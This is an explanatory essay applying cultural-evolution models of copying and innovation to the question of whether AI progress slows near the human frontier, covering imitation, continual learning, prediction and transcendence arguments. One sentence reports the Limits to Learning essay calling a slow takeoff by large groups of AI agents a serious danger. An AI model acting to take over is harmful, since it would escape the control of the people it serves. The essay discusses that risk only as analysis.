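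Critical learning works only if learners can tell when copying has failed. Someone who copies a bad fishing method can easily see that the net is empty. But if a village copies a useless remedy for an illness that most people recover from anyway, nearly everyone who takes it gets better. Nobody has a reason to investigate, so the remedy can last for centuries. The calculation above also assumes that checking takes no time or effort, and the advantage of critical learning shrinks as checking requires more of either.

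A learner can also stop investigating too soon. Ehn and Laland modelled tools such as an axe, which starts as a rock and gains a sharpened edge and a handle. Each step makes the axe more useful but harder to copy. If learners copy each step correctly 95% of the time, only about 60% copy a ten-step axe in full. When learners investigate only if the copied axe falls below some standard, many get stuck at that standard. In one example, individuals did best by settling for three steps, but the group would have done best if everyone insisted on six. This is because an improvement also benefits the people who copy it later.

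Learners who always tried to improve what they had copied, however good it already was, added the most to their culture's knowledge. But when each improvement was worth less than the last, they were individually worse off than learners who stopped once what they had was good enough.

### Why copiers won a tournament

Copying did much better in a tournament run by Rendell and colleagues (2010) and reported in *Why Copy Others?*. Entrants submitted strategies for learning in a changing simulated world and competed for 10,000 euros, according to the blog MindBlog (2010). In each round, a simulated agent could try a new behaviour, watch others, or use a behaviour it already knew and receive the payoff. A behaviour with a high payoff in one round might have a low payoff later. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

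The most successful strategies copied heavily, even when copying was no easier than finding things out alone. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying and took into account the age of each piece of information.

Heavy copying worked well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. An agent that had tried ten behaviours would use the best one, and an observer could copy it without trying the other nine. Rogers' copiers lack this advantage because they choose whom to copy at random, so their chance of copying someone at the right fishing ground is just the share of people who go there.

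Someone still had to try those ten behaviours before others could copy them. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* analyses a similar game in which some agents only copy and others only explore. Copiers do well when they are rare, but their payoff falls towards zero as they replace the explorers. The tournament tested which strategies could outcompete others, not which ones add most to a population's knowledge.

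### When there is too much to learn

Even learners who check everything and keep improving it may run out of time. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, pointed out that each generation has more to learn than the last before it can add anything. He changed Henrich's equation so that the loss from copying, α, is multiplied by the amount of knowledge already accumulated. Knowledge then stops growing when it reaches

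z_max = (β/α)(0.577 + ln N)

As before, β measures how much learners' results vary and N is the number of learners. Going from a thousand learners to a million raises this ceiling by only 92%, while halving α doubles it.

Mesoudi's second model shows more clearly where the ceiling comes from. Each person has a lifetime budget of effort, λ (lambda). They first copy the ideas of the previous generation in order, because each idea depends on the one before it, and each costs c_s to copy. They spend whatever effort is left on looking for the next idea, at a cost of c_i per attempt. Eventually copying takes up nearly the whole budget. The longest chain of ideas that a population can maintain is about

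(λ − c_i) / c_s

The first row of the table uses values from some of Mesoudi's simulations, and the others change one value at a time.

| | λ | c_i | c_s | Longest chain of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 198 |
| Inventing costs half as much | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 199 |
| People have 10% more time to learn | 1,100 | 10 | 5 | 218 |
| Copying costs half as much | 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 396 |

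Making invention easier barely affects the ceiling, although it can help a population reach it sooner. Giving people more time to learn raises the ceiling in proportion, and making copying easier, through better teaching, printing or the internet, raises it most. A larger population finds better versions of each idea, but adding people stops helping once they have found the best versions, because it doesn't give anyone a longer life in which to learn.

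Mesoudi also tried letting both costs fall as knowledge grew. Knowledge increased slowly at first, then quickly, before levelling off because he assumed that the cost of learning never reaches zero.

There is good evidence that reaching the frontier of knowledge takes longer than it used to. British students learn mathematics in roughly the order in which people discovered it, and Mesoudi found that even at master's level they learn nothing first discovered after about 1900. He also cites Benjamin Jones's estimates that the age at which scientists and inventors are most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000, because training took longer. These findings are much weaker evidence that a ceiling is close. Someone who makes a first discovery at 38 still has decades left to work, and most people don't need to know all of mathematics to add to one branch of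 it.

Mesoudi's model leaves out this kind of specialisation, since everyone learns the same chain of ideas from the beginning. If one person studies medicine and another metallurgy, each can spend a lifetime learning part of what the society knows, and together they can know far more than either could alone. But the surgeon and the metallurgist may each know half of what it takes to make an artificial hip and never meet. Mesoudi acknowledges that combining ideas from separate lines of work is probably a major source of innovation, and that his model omits it.

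### What inventors need to know

People can improve a technology without understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts, then passed on the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels became faster along the chain, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster. In some chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't produce faster wheels. The theories were often wrong or incomplete, and they narrowed the range of arrangements the next person tried.

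Boyd and colleagues describe something similar among Inuit hunters in West Greenland. When guns arrived, hunters couldn't use them from a kayak because the kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a partly submerged board to the stern of his kayak, in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The board was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but hid their crude versions below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards turned out to keep the kayak steady enough to shoot from, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into a keel.

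In both cases people started from something that already worked, changed it a little and could quickly see the result. Finding a useful combination among a huge number of useless ones is much harder. People faced this harder task in the experiment by Yaman and colleagues, where those who saw symbols instead of stones and branches did no better than chance. Simulations in the same paper suggest why.

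The simulated inventors start with six basic items and combine up to three at a time. An inventor with ten items already has 285 possible combinations, few of which produce anything. Some inventors also have semantic knowledge, which covers how things relate and what they are for. A small neural network learns it from combinations that have worked. If red paint and blue paint have been useful in similar ways, the network treats them as similar, so an inventor who succeeds with red paint and a log will probably try blue paint next. Children inherit their parents' semantic knowledge but have to start again with the six basic items.

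Populations with only semantic knowledge, or only the ability to copy successful inventors, did better than those with neither but soon levelled off. Populations with both discovered about twice as many items as those that could only copy. Copying gave inventors more examples of what worked, which improved their guesses about what to try next.

This is consistent with the wheel experiment. Knowing that paint goes on wood is much less than understanding why it sticks, but it is enough to keep someone from trying paint on fire. Yaman and colleagues warn that such knowledge can also steer people away from strange combinations that would have worked, much as the written theories did in the wheel experiment.

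### What changes when the learner is a machine

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI to a simulation like the fishing village. People could investigate, copy one another or copy the AI without penalty. After each round, the simulation reset the AI's knowledge to the population's average. In the long run, people knew no more than they would have without copying. Making the AI unavailable whenever people would have done better on their own reduced their reliance on it, but didn't change how much they knew in the long run.

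People did learn more when they checked the AI's answers and investigated for themselves if an answer was wrong, or when the AI could investigate the world reliably and with little effort. An AI that investigated with little effort but unreliably made matters worse unless people checked its answers. In another version, each time people learned from the AI, their own chance of finding things out fell by 10%. When the AI was the only one they could copy, this left even a population that checked its answers knowing less than it otherwise would have.

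This simulated AI's knowledge always matches the average person's, so the simulation doesn't test whether a model could get further by combining what different people know. Like the simulated AI, a real model that learns only from human writing depends on people to keep finding things out. If asking the model is easier than investigating, fewer people may investigate, and later models will have less new knowledge to learn from.

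Out-of-date knowledge is a bigger problem in some subjects than in others. If the fishing village had no storms, copiers would catch 20 fish regardless of how many copiers there were, provided that somebody had once searched. Advice about software or medicine can become wrong within a few years. A proof from 1850 is still valid, so a model can learn it from an old book without harm, although copying the proof doesn't produce a new theorem.

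Mesoudi's ceiling applies to machines much less than Rogers' paradox does. A language model can train on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Developers can copy its weights exactly, so the copies don't have to relearn the basics as each human generation does, and developers pay for the training once, however many copies they run. They may pay again when they train a new model from scratch, but that costs far less than training every copy separately. In Mesoudi's terms, λ is enormous and c_s is tiny. The same system can also learn both medicine and metallurgy, so it has less need to specialise.

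Reading does little to reduce c_i, the cost of trying something that nobody has tried. A model's broad knowledge of how things relate may help it choose promising experiments, as semantic knowledge did for the simulated inventors. But if nobody has tested a new alloy in the human body, the result isn't in any text, and someone has to run the test. Reinforcement learning lets a model make its own attempts. These take little time or money when the test is running a program, but a lot of both when it is following patients for ten years.

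## The case that AI slows down near the human frontier

Language models learn existing knowledge far more easily than they, or anyone else, can add to it. People who expect AI to slow down near the human frontier start from some version of this difference. They give four main explanations for it, which apply to different kinds of system.

| Argument | Why progress would slow | Which learners it covers |
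|---|---|---|
| Culture overhang | The ready-made knowledge runs out | Anything that starts by absorbing human culture |
| Emulation | The training target is human writing | Models that only imitate |
| Need for data | New facts have to come from the world | Any learner, human or machine |
| Fixed weights | A model can't keep building on its own new ideas | Models whose weights stay the same while they work |

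Because developers also use reinforcement learning, an argument that covers only imitation tells us little about the models they currently release.

### Culture made for human learners

In Henrich's model, the skills that are hardest to copy decay first, so the ones that survive tend to be learnable. Textbooks, notation and recipes have all been through this kind of selection. Human culture has also come to consist of parts that people can easily recombine.

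If AI systems learn in roughly the way people do, they should also find human culture easy to learn. They would quickly absorb the culture overhang, which is the stock of existing human knowledge that an AI can learn far faster than people created it, and make some easy discoveries just beyond it. They would then slow down, because nobody has worked out the remaining knowledge and made it easy to learn.

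A culture overhang includes the ideas people have already worked out, not just a large amount of data. If people had spent the millennia before 1500 recording and labelling everything they did, an AI trained on those records would have plenty of data but no calculus or germ theory. It would have to work out germ theory from recordings of sick people and dirty wells, while a modern model can read it in a sentence.

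Supporters of the argument also predict that people will find it unexpectedly easy to keep up with AI, because AI will be advancing more slowly by then and its ideas may still be of a kind that people can learn. They regard this prediction as more speculative than the slowdown itself.

The premises imply only that AI progress will slow relative to its own earlier pace. Suppose AI systems absorb in one year what took people 300 years to discover, and from then on make discoveries five times as fast as all human researchers together. Their progress has slowed by a factor of 60, but it is still faster than human progress. The argument also applies to systems that learn by trial and error, since they too run out of ready-made knowledge. But how easily an AI learns from human culture is poor evidence of how fast it will make discoveries without it.

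The premise that AI and people learn alike is also only partly true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from laboratory data to predict the shapes of proteins. No person can do this by eye, so there was no human skill for it to copy. Some people draw the opposite conclusion about takeoff from the same overhang, since an AI that suddenly became able to use all of it might advance very quickly.

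The prediction that people will keep up is weaker. A model that learned from human explanations may well write good ones, but people also need time to read them. METR's *Q* (2026), a survey of discovery rates by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who in August 2026 expected AI to prove more than a thousand conjectures a month. He thought that by the end of the year about 99% of mathematicians' current questions would be solved, and that nobody would understand most of the answers. METR calls this an extreme view. Still, nobody could study a thousand proofs a month, however clearly the AI wrote them. AI could also slow down and still produce results that baffle people.

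### Emulating human writing

In 2023 Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the common case for expecting AI to shoot past people, that there is nothing special about human ability, doesn't work for a model whose ability comes from emulating what people write. It works for chess, where nothing changes at the strength of the world champion, so a program rapidly approaching that level will probably pass it rapidly too. But if a model answers legal questions well because it reproduces what lawyers would say, it has less and less to gain from closer reproduction as it approaches the best lawyers. He therefore thought it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to GPT-4 far into the superhuman range.

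He limited this to what models learn from text. The training process itself might become much better than people at finding patterns in language, for instance, because that ability doesn't come from copying people.

To explain what a text model is heading towards, Cotton-Barratt described three steps, from an ideal to the models that exist:

- **W_Omega** is the true distribution of human writing. Given the start of any text, it supplies the right probability for every continuation, taking into account what people might have written in slightly different worlds, including some a little way into the future.
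- **W_Text** is the closest anyone could get to W_Omega by training a neural network on all the text that actually exists. The network can be very large but not astronomically so, and the training might use all of the world's present computing power for a year.
- **W_i** is an actual model, which has learned from less text and predicts it less well. Cotton-Barratt compared it to an inebriated version of W_Text.

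He illustrated the gap between W_Omega and W_Text with a text that gives the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit number. W_Omega would usually continue the text correctly, presumably because people who write down such a remainder have usually calculated it. W_Text would almost always be wrong, because a network can do only limited calculation before producing each token.

W_Omega is not limited to human ability. To predict everyone's writing, it would need a model of everyone who might be writing, which is harder than being any one of them. Cotton-Barratt thought it might contain more knowledge about the world than humanity has, and might identify which untested theories were plausible next steps for science. It would be much less useful for radically new science. When a text describes a technology far beyond our own, the most likely explanation is that it is fiction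 or a mistake, so W_Omega would continue the text accordingly.

So even in Cotton-Barratt's own account, the ideal lies above human level. One critic went further, replying that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence and that training text also contains material no person composed, such as the output of statistical software. Cotton-Barratt answered that he was predicting a bend in the trend rather than a ceiling. Near human level, the mechanism that had been driving improvement would stop working, and others, probably a bit slower, would have to take over.

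Cotton-Barratt had two such mechanisms in mind. One was scaffolding, which is software that prompts a model and feeds its answers into further steps. Scaffolding can improve a model's answers by giving it time to reflect, just as people answer better when they don't have to reply at once. He thought that if reflection were the only improvement, performance might stop close to the human frontier, at what groups of people could do by working slowly and carefully. But developers could train a new model on the results, let it reflect, and repeat. He guessed that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might be worth years or decades of human progress in learning to think better.

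The other mechanism was fine-tuning a model to succeed at a task rather than to match a human example. He expected this to produce superhuman performance where success is easy to measure, as with choosing chess moves. For a task such as building a profitable company, he thought developers would not have enough data in the near future.

The argument is mostly sound for a model that only imitates, although such a model could surpass any one person by combining many people's knowledge. As a forecast for AI in general, it depends on Cotton-Barratt's guess that the other mechanisms would be slower. METR recalls that in April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. By August 2026 models had made discoveries in many fields. METR suggests that a possible reason is the shift from training on human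 data to training directly against the real world. If so, Cotton-Barratt described the limits of imitation well, but developers found a way around them sooner than his guess implied.

### A new kind of library

Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, and several social scientists reach a similar conclusion from the history of culture. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), compares language models to writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a buyer can act on it without knowing how the goods were made. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the work of millions of earlier letter writers.

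Such technologies depend on people to innovate, which means acting on a changing world, forming theories about it, revising them when they turn out to be wrong and choosing new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that without this innovation there would be nothing worth imitating. They do not think that more data and computing power will turn language models into agents that can innovate, but they allow that some other artificial system might do so one day, since human brains do. An earlier statement of the view, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to match what every child achieves. *AI as social technology* restates the position and calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

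This leads to a milder prediction than a stall. Print helped people make and spread many discoveries. If language models are like print, human science could speed up a lot while people continue to do the discovering. Farrell and colleagues also think models might find patterns across human knowledge that no individual has noticed, especially if developers set up models with different perspectives to debate one another.

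That last possibility shows the limits of the comparison. A technology that only reorganises what people know can still produce something that none of them knew, as a price does, so calling a model a cultural technology doesn't settle how far its output can go. The comparison also suits imitation better than reinforcement learning with a verifier. Farrell and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning, but the kind in which people rate the answers, and a verifier needs no such ratings. METR quotes Anthropic's account of a staff member, not a mathematician, who asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model, which seems unlike anything a library catalogue could do.

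### Why thinking can't replace evidence

The essay *Limits to Learning* argues more broadly that a lack of data limits every intelligence, whether it runs on neurons or chips. Drawing on Henrich's work on culture, it compares ways of learning to gears. Evolution by natural selection is first gear, trial and error within a lifetime is second, and imitating what others have found out is third. Anyone who reaches the edge of what others know has nothing left to imitate and must shift back down to second. The essay gives the example of a child prodigy who masters existing techniques at 15 instead of 25. The prodigy reaches the same edge earlier, but further progress is just as hard and depends largely on luck.

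On this view, a very intelligent machine would face the same problem. The essay cites scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. It treats model size as the amount of thinking and data as the amount of observation. Enlarging the model without adding data brings smaller and smaller gains. The essay presents physicists as already being in this position. Hundreds of years ago they could test new theories in the back garden, but now they need machines costing billions, and without new results they can't make progress however long they think.

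*Limits to Learning* addresses an apparent counterexample, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games and in days surpassed what people had learned over centuries. The paper attributes this to the practically unlimited data the program got by playing against itself. A computer can reproduce Go exactly because people invented the game, but it can't do the same for the world as a whole.

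The core of this argument is valid for any learner. If nobody has measured a harbour's depth, and everything known about it fits either 10 metres or 20, no amount of intelligence will reveal which is right. But only certain kinds of question have this limit, and the essay applies it too broadly.

A machine can produce its own evidence in mathematics, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. A mathematical proof follows from its assumptions, so a mathematician can find one without measuring anything, and a computer can check it. Much of programming is similar.

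Existing evidence can also contain more than people have noticed. According to the essay, Einstein's theories came from recombining ideas already present in his culture, such as Maxwell's equations and Riemann's geometry, and his was the first brain in which they combined successfully. If so, physicists took one of their field's largest steps mainly by thinking about results they already had. And if many people were trying combinations and one got lucky, a company that can run a million copies of a model has a great many chances to get lucky too.

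*Limits to Learning* argues that data matters more than intelligence by asking whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to the next fifty years of research papers. Most people would probably take the papers. But the papers would contain other people's thinking as well as their measurements, so the choice doesn't separate data from intelligence. A fairer comparison would offer fifty years of raw laboratory readings with no explanations. The scaling laws don't separate data from intelligence well either, because a model can also think more by working longer on a question, without becoming larger.

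The need for data is a good reason to expect uneven progress, with slower advances where evidence takes time to collect, but it cannot be the only cause. METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in roughly the first half of 2026. Yet METR saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including work on the chess program Stockfish, although computers can quickly test many of those improvements too. METR's possible explanations include differences in spending, difficulty and secrecy.

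People also need data from the world, so the argument gives a reason to expect AI to advance more slowly after it reaches the human frontier than before, but no reason to expect it to advance only as fast as people do. *Limits to Learning* expresses doubt that a single AI could take over the world in one attempt, but describes a slower takeoff by large groups of AI agents as a serious danger.

### The sealed datacentre

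Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future brain-like AI, thinks language models lack people's ability to keep developing new ideas without new data from outside. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines sealing a country of human geniuses in a datacentre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. He thinks they would create new sciences and new schools of philosophy in that time, but he doesn't believe a country of language models would produce anything comparable.

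Byrnes argues that a language model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, is not enough for building up knowledge, though he accepts that it is enough for keeping track of information. The model's weights are usually fixed, so what it learns during a task has to stay in that window. By contrast, a person who spends twenty years in a career becomes a different thinker, and each new idea makes others possible. Learning algorithms such as the one in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, also work this way, by changing the network's weights after experience.

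Byrnes argues that a real network can't learn how to learn by watching a learner, because it can't use fixed weights to reproduce millions of weight changes that build on one another. He considers a network that watches a game-playing program improve at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, after which the network's own weights are frozen. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the program's learning algorithm and run it, but a real network could not. In his view, a network might imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it could not imitate the learning in between well enough to carry on for years into a field that nobody has invented yet.

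Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model would fail at difficult problems that went beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. For each new token, the model would have to work all this out in one pass through a limited number of layers, using weights that had not been updated on the textbooks.

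Other researchers replied to Byrnes that a model can write explanations for itself and read them back, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write the kind that help it most. Byrnes considers such notes just another textbook, and points out that owning unread mathematics books doesn't make anyone a mathematician. This is a good answer if the model's notes are no easier for it to use than the original books. The argument about layers doesn't settle whether training can make them much easier to use, which has to be tested by experiment.

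Another reply was that the problem comes from the network's design and has little to do with imitation. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of steps in each pass, however it is trained. This is correct, and Byrnes has since endorsed the more general claim that reinforcement learning can't teach a network with fixed weights to do this either. His argument is therefore broader than its title suggests, and adding a verifier during training does not avoid it.

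Changing the weights does avoid this problem, and developers do that every time they train a new model. New models such as GPT-6 Astra learn partly from earlier models' text, so if one model wrote down a useful new concept, a later one could learn it through ordinary training. Byrnes agrees that a system which repeatedly trained on its own output would be a genuine continual learner. He doubts that language models sealed off from people could invent useful concepts and teach them to themselves this way, but he leaves his defence of that belief for another time. The sealed datacentre argument is therefore strong when applied to a model with frozen weights, but much weaker when applied to an AI company that keeps training new models.

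It is also hard to say which discoveries would count against Byrnes. He doesn't count a new result if an outsider can understand it at once, because a model can get that far by combining familiar concepts. A theory that took specialists weeks to learn might qualify, but a proof they could follow in an afternoon probably wouldn't, even if it solved a famous problem. By this standard, if people easily kept up with AI's discoveries, as the culture overhang argument predicts, that would suggest Byrnes was right about what models lack. But much valuable research needs no new concepts, so AI could pass the human frontier in many fields without meeting his standard.

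Byrnes used to call himself an "LLM plateau-ist" (LLM stands for large language model). In a later note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he called "plateau" a poor choice of word, because a system's test score can stall while its skills improve. For example, a chess engine would be stuck at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, however much its chess improved. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he told the podcast host Liron that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can now do. He still expects them to remain weaker than people at building new concepts on top of other new concepts.

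Byrnes does not expect AI as a whole to stop there. He thinks that someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that learns continually, as the brain does, through reinforcement learning and planning. He told Liron that once such a system reached human level, a version running a hundred times faster would also be possible, and so would a million copies communicating directly with one another.

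## The case that imitation alone can surpass the people imitated

Cotton-Barratt expected progress from imitation to slow near human level, but he thought a perfect predictor of human writing might know more than humanity does. Others expect imitation to go further in practice, mainly because predicting what someone will write can take more skill than writing it, and because a model that learns from millions of people can combine their knowledge and cancel out some of their mistakes.

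### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that training keeps rewarding a language model for improving even after it is as intelligent as the people who wrote the text. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two primes. The person who made the page chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Factoring is harder than multiplying even for numbers this small, and no published method could do it in practice for primes several hundred digits long.

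Ordinary text can have the same property. Scientists only have to observe an experiment to report what happened, but a model predicting the results section of their paper has to anticipate what they saw.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws of their motion. A model trained to predict each entry in his journal would do better if it found those laws, because it could then predict when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky, even though Brahe couldn't have explained this himself.

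The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit agreed that the training target has no ceiling at human level, but objected that a target's difficulty is little evidence of ability in a model that falls far short of it. Christiano imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the code, so in one sense the game is extremely hard. But a program that wins a third of the time has achieved nothing, because guessing would do as well. Kulveit pointed out that people try to predict lottery numbers, but trying doesn't show that they have any unusual ability.

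They also questioned how much a model's target reveals about the way it thinks. Yudkowsky had observed that models learn to predict human errors, which takes more understanding than making them. Kulveit replied that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the same faulty reasoning, and that random errors are rarely worth predicting. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people are also predictors at some level, because brains learn to predict their next sensory input.

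Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what people would say or do, or by writing out the reasoning it predicts they would use. To predict a trial's verdict, for instance, a model could guess directly or write out how a thoughtful person would reason about the case. If the written reasoning gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano thought each approach was better in some ways. The more a model relies on copied steps, the stronger Cotton-Barratt's reason for expecting a slowdown near human level.

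### An experiment with missing information

The experiments in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) help show when a predictor learns something that the source of its data never knew. The paper starts from a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about murder mysteries. A model that can predict the murderer's name must have worked it out from the clues. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues later, and so never had to solve the crime.

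In one experiment, a simple computer program applied a fixed rule four times to a row of 32 zeros and ones. A model was given the starting row with some digits missing and had to predict the final row. While the program only had to apply the rule, the model also had to work out what the missing digits might have been. It eventually predicted the final row as well as the available information allowed, but the computing power this took grew exponentially with the number of missing digits. One would expect this if the model had learned to try every possibility, since 10 missing digits can be filled in 1,024 ways and 20 in over a million.

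In another, easier experiment, the program produced long sequences of eight symbols, using a table of the probability that each symbol would follow each other symbol. The model saw the table with parts missing. It learned to use the parts it could see and to estimate the rest by counting which symbols had followed which earlier in the sequence. The program never estimated anything, so the model had learned a skill its source did not use.

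Finzi and colleagues think that a model may need to learn more structure than the program that generated its data contains, and that there is likely no fixed limit on how much more. They also warn that the structure a model learns may be useless for a particular task.

These results support both sides of the argument about Yudkowsky's post. Prediction can teach a model skills that the source lacked, but only if the model has enough computing power to learn them. Estimating a few missing probabilities took little computing power, while factoring a 600-digit number would take far too much. Predicting the positions of Brahe's planets probably falls somewhere in between. The laws are simple once you know them, but Johannes Kepler had to study Brahe's data for a long time to find that planets move in ellipses. If Anyone Builds It concedes that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply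 Newton's mechanics, and that current methods may not be enough, though nothing rules out success in principle.

### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham starts from what people know and which parts of it they write down, and describes five mechanisms by which imitators can surpass people.

The simplest way an imitator can surpass the people it imitates is by averaging their answers, which cancels out some of their random mistakes, as it did for the three villagers in the first section.

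Specialisation helps because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose one radiologist labels scans of children and another labels scans of animals. A model trained on both sets of labels could do better across all the scans than either radiologist.

Interpolation means filling in an answer between things that different people know. For example, two gardeners might each grow 20 kilograms of beans. One has found that leaving out manure reduces the yield by 4 kilograms, and the other that watering less reduces it by 6. Neither has tried doing both. An AI that learned from both gardeners' notes could predict that doing both would yield 10 kilograms. This is essentially an example from Cunningham's mathematical model, in which the effects add up. In a real garden they might not, and the AI would then confidently give the wrong answer. Cunningham's own example is translation between two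 languages when no single person speaks both, though he knew of no explicit confirmation that an AI had done this.

Cunningham uses "priors" to mean the assumptions a learner makes about what patterns to expect. If astronomers' records contain a cycle that nobody has noticed, a model with different assumptions might pick it up. It could be hard to get the model to use what it had learned in its answers. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it might give the answer an astronomer would give. It might give a better answer if asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", because it would then be predicting an observation.

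Tacit knowledge is what people use without being able to explain it. Most people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. Cunningham cites a model that learned from people's judgements of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He notes that the human writers may not have been trying to meet the same criteria as the judges. The example also goes beyond pure imitation, because the model trained on ratings.

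According to Cunningham, only interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge could let a model beat the best person on every question, and he had little evidence for the first two. He had found no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could, or of a language model outperforming people because of better priors. Since the 1950s, however, researchers have found that even basic statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a small number of signs.

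### The arithmetic of majority voting

Noise is the best understood of these mechanisms, because it works in the same way as a vote. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The group is therefore right 64.8% of the time, although none of its members does better than 60%. Larger groups do better still, unless the members are usually wrong.

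| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The gain depends on the voters making different mistakes. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook and so always give the same answers, the majority of a hundred voters is still right only 60% of the time. If they share a misconception about a fifth of the questions, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many people vote.

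When a question has more than two possible answers, a group's most common answer can be right even if its members are usually wrong. Suppose 100 people name the capital of a distant country, and only 20 of them know it. If the other 80 guess different cities, the correct answer will probably get the most votes. If 30 of them name the same wrong city, the correct answer will lose.

### When sampling beats the best expert

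A language model can produce the same result as a vote without holding one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this lets a model trained on experts' output score higher than the best of those experts, which they call transcendence.

They consider k experts, each equally likely to have answered any question in the training data. An expert's behaviour is a set of probabilities, fᵢ(y|x), that expert i gives answer y to question x. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model learns the average of all the experts:

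f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model samples each answer from the probabilities it has learned, it effectively picks an expert at random for every question, so its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. If the experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model's expected score is 60. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so plain sampling never beats the best expert, however good the training.

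Developers can adjust how a model chooses its answers with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures shift probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most probable answer, the one that would win a vote among the experts.

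Suppose three chess players are in the same difficult position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder. If each has a different favourite blunder, the model learns a probability of 40% for the best move and 20% for each blunder. If they all make the same blunder, the model learns a probability of 60% for that blunder.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, if the blunders differ | Chance of the best move, if the blunder is shared |
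|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 2% |

All three players blunder more often than not in this position. A model trained on players who make different blunders almost never blunders at a low temperature, but when the players share a blunder, lowering the temperature makes the model play worse than any of them.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model beats the best expert it learned from at all sufficiently low sampling temperatures if and only if always choosing the model's most probable answer beats that expert. Even a model trained on one person's work can surpass that person if they know the right answers but make random slips, because the model can learn to leave out the slips.

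### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from the chess website Lichess. They trained several small language models to predict the text of games, but showed each model only games by players rated below a certain limit. The models never saw a board, and nobody told them the rules. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost.

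At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, roughly the rating of the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them.

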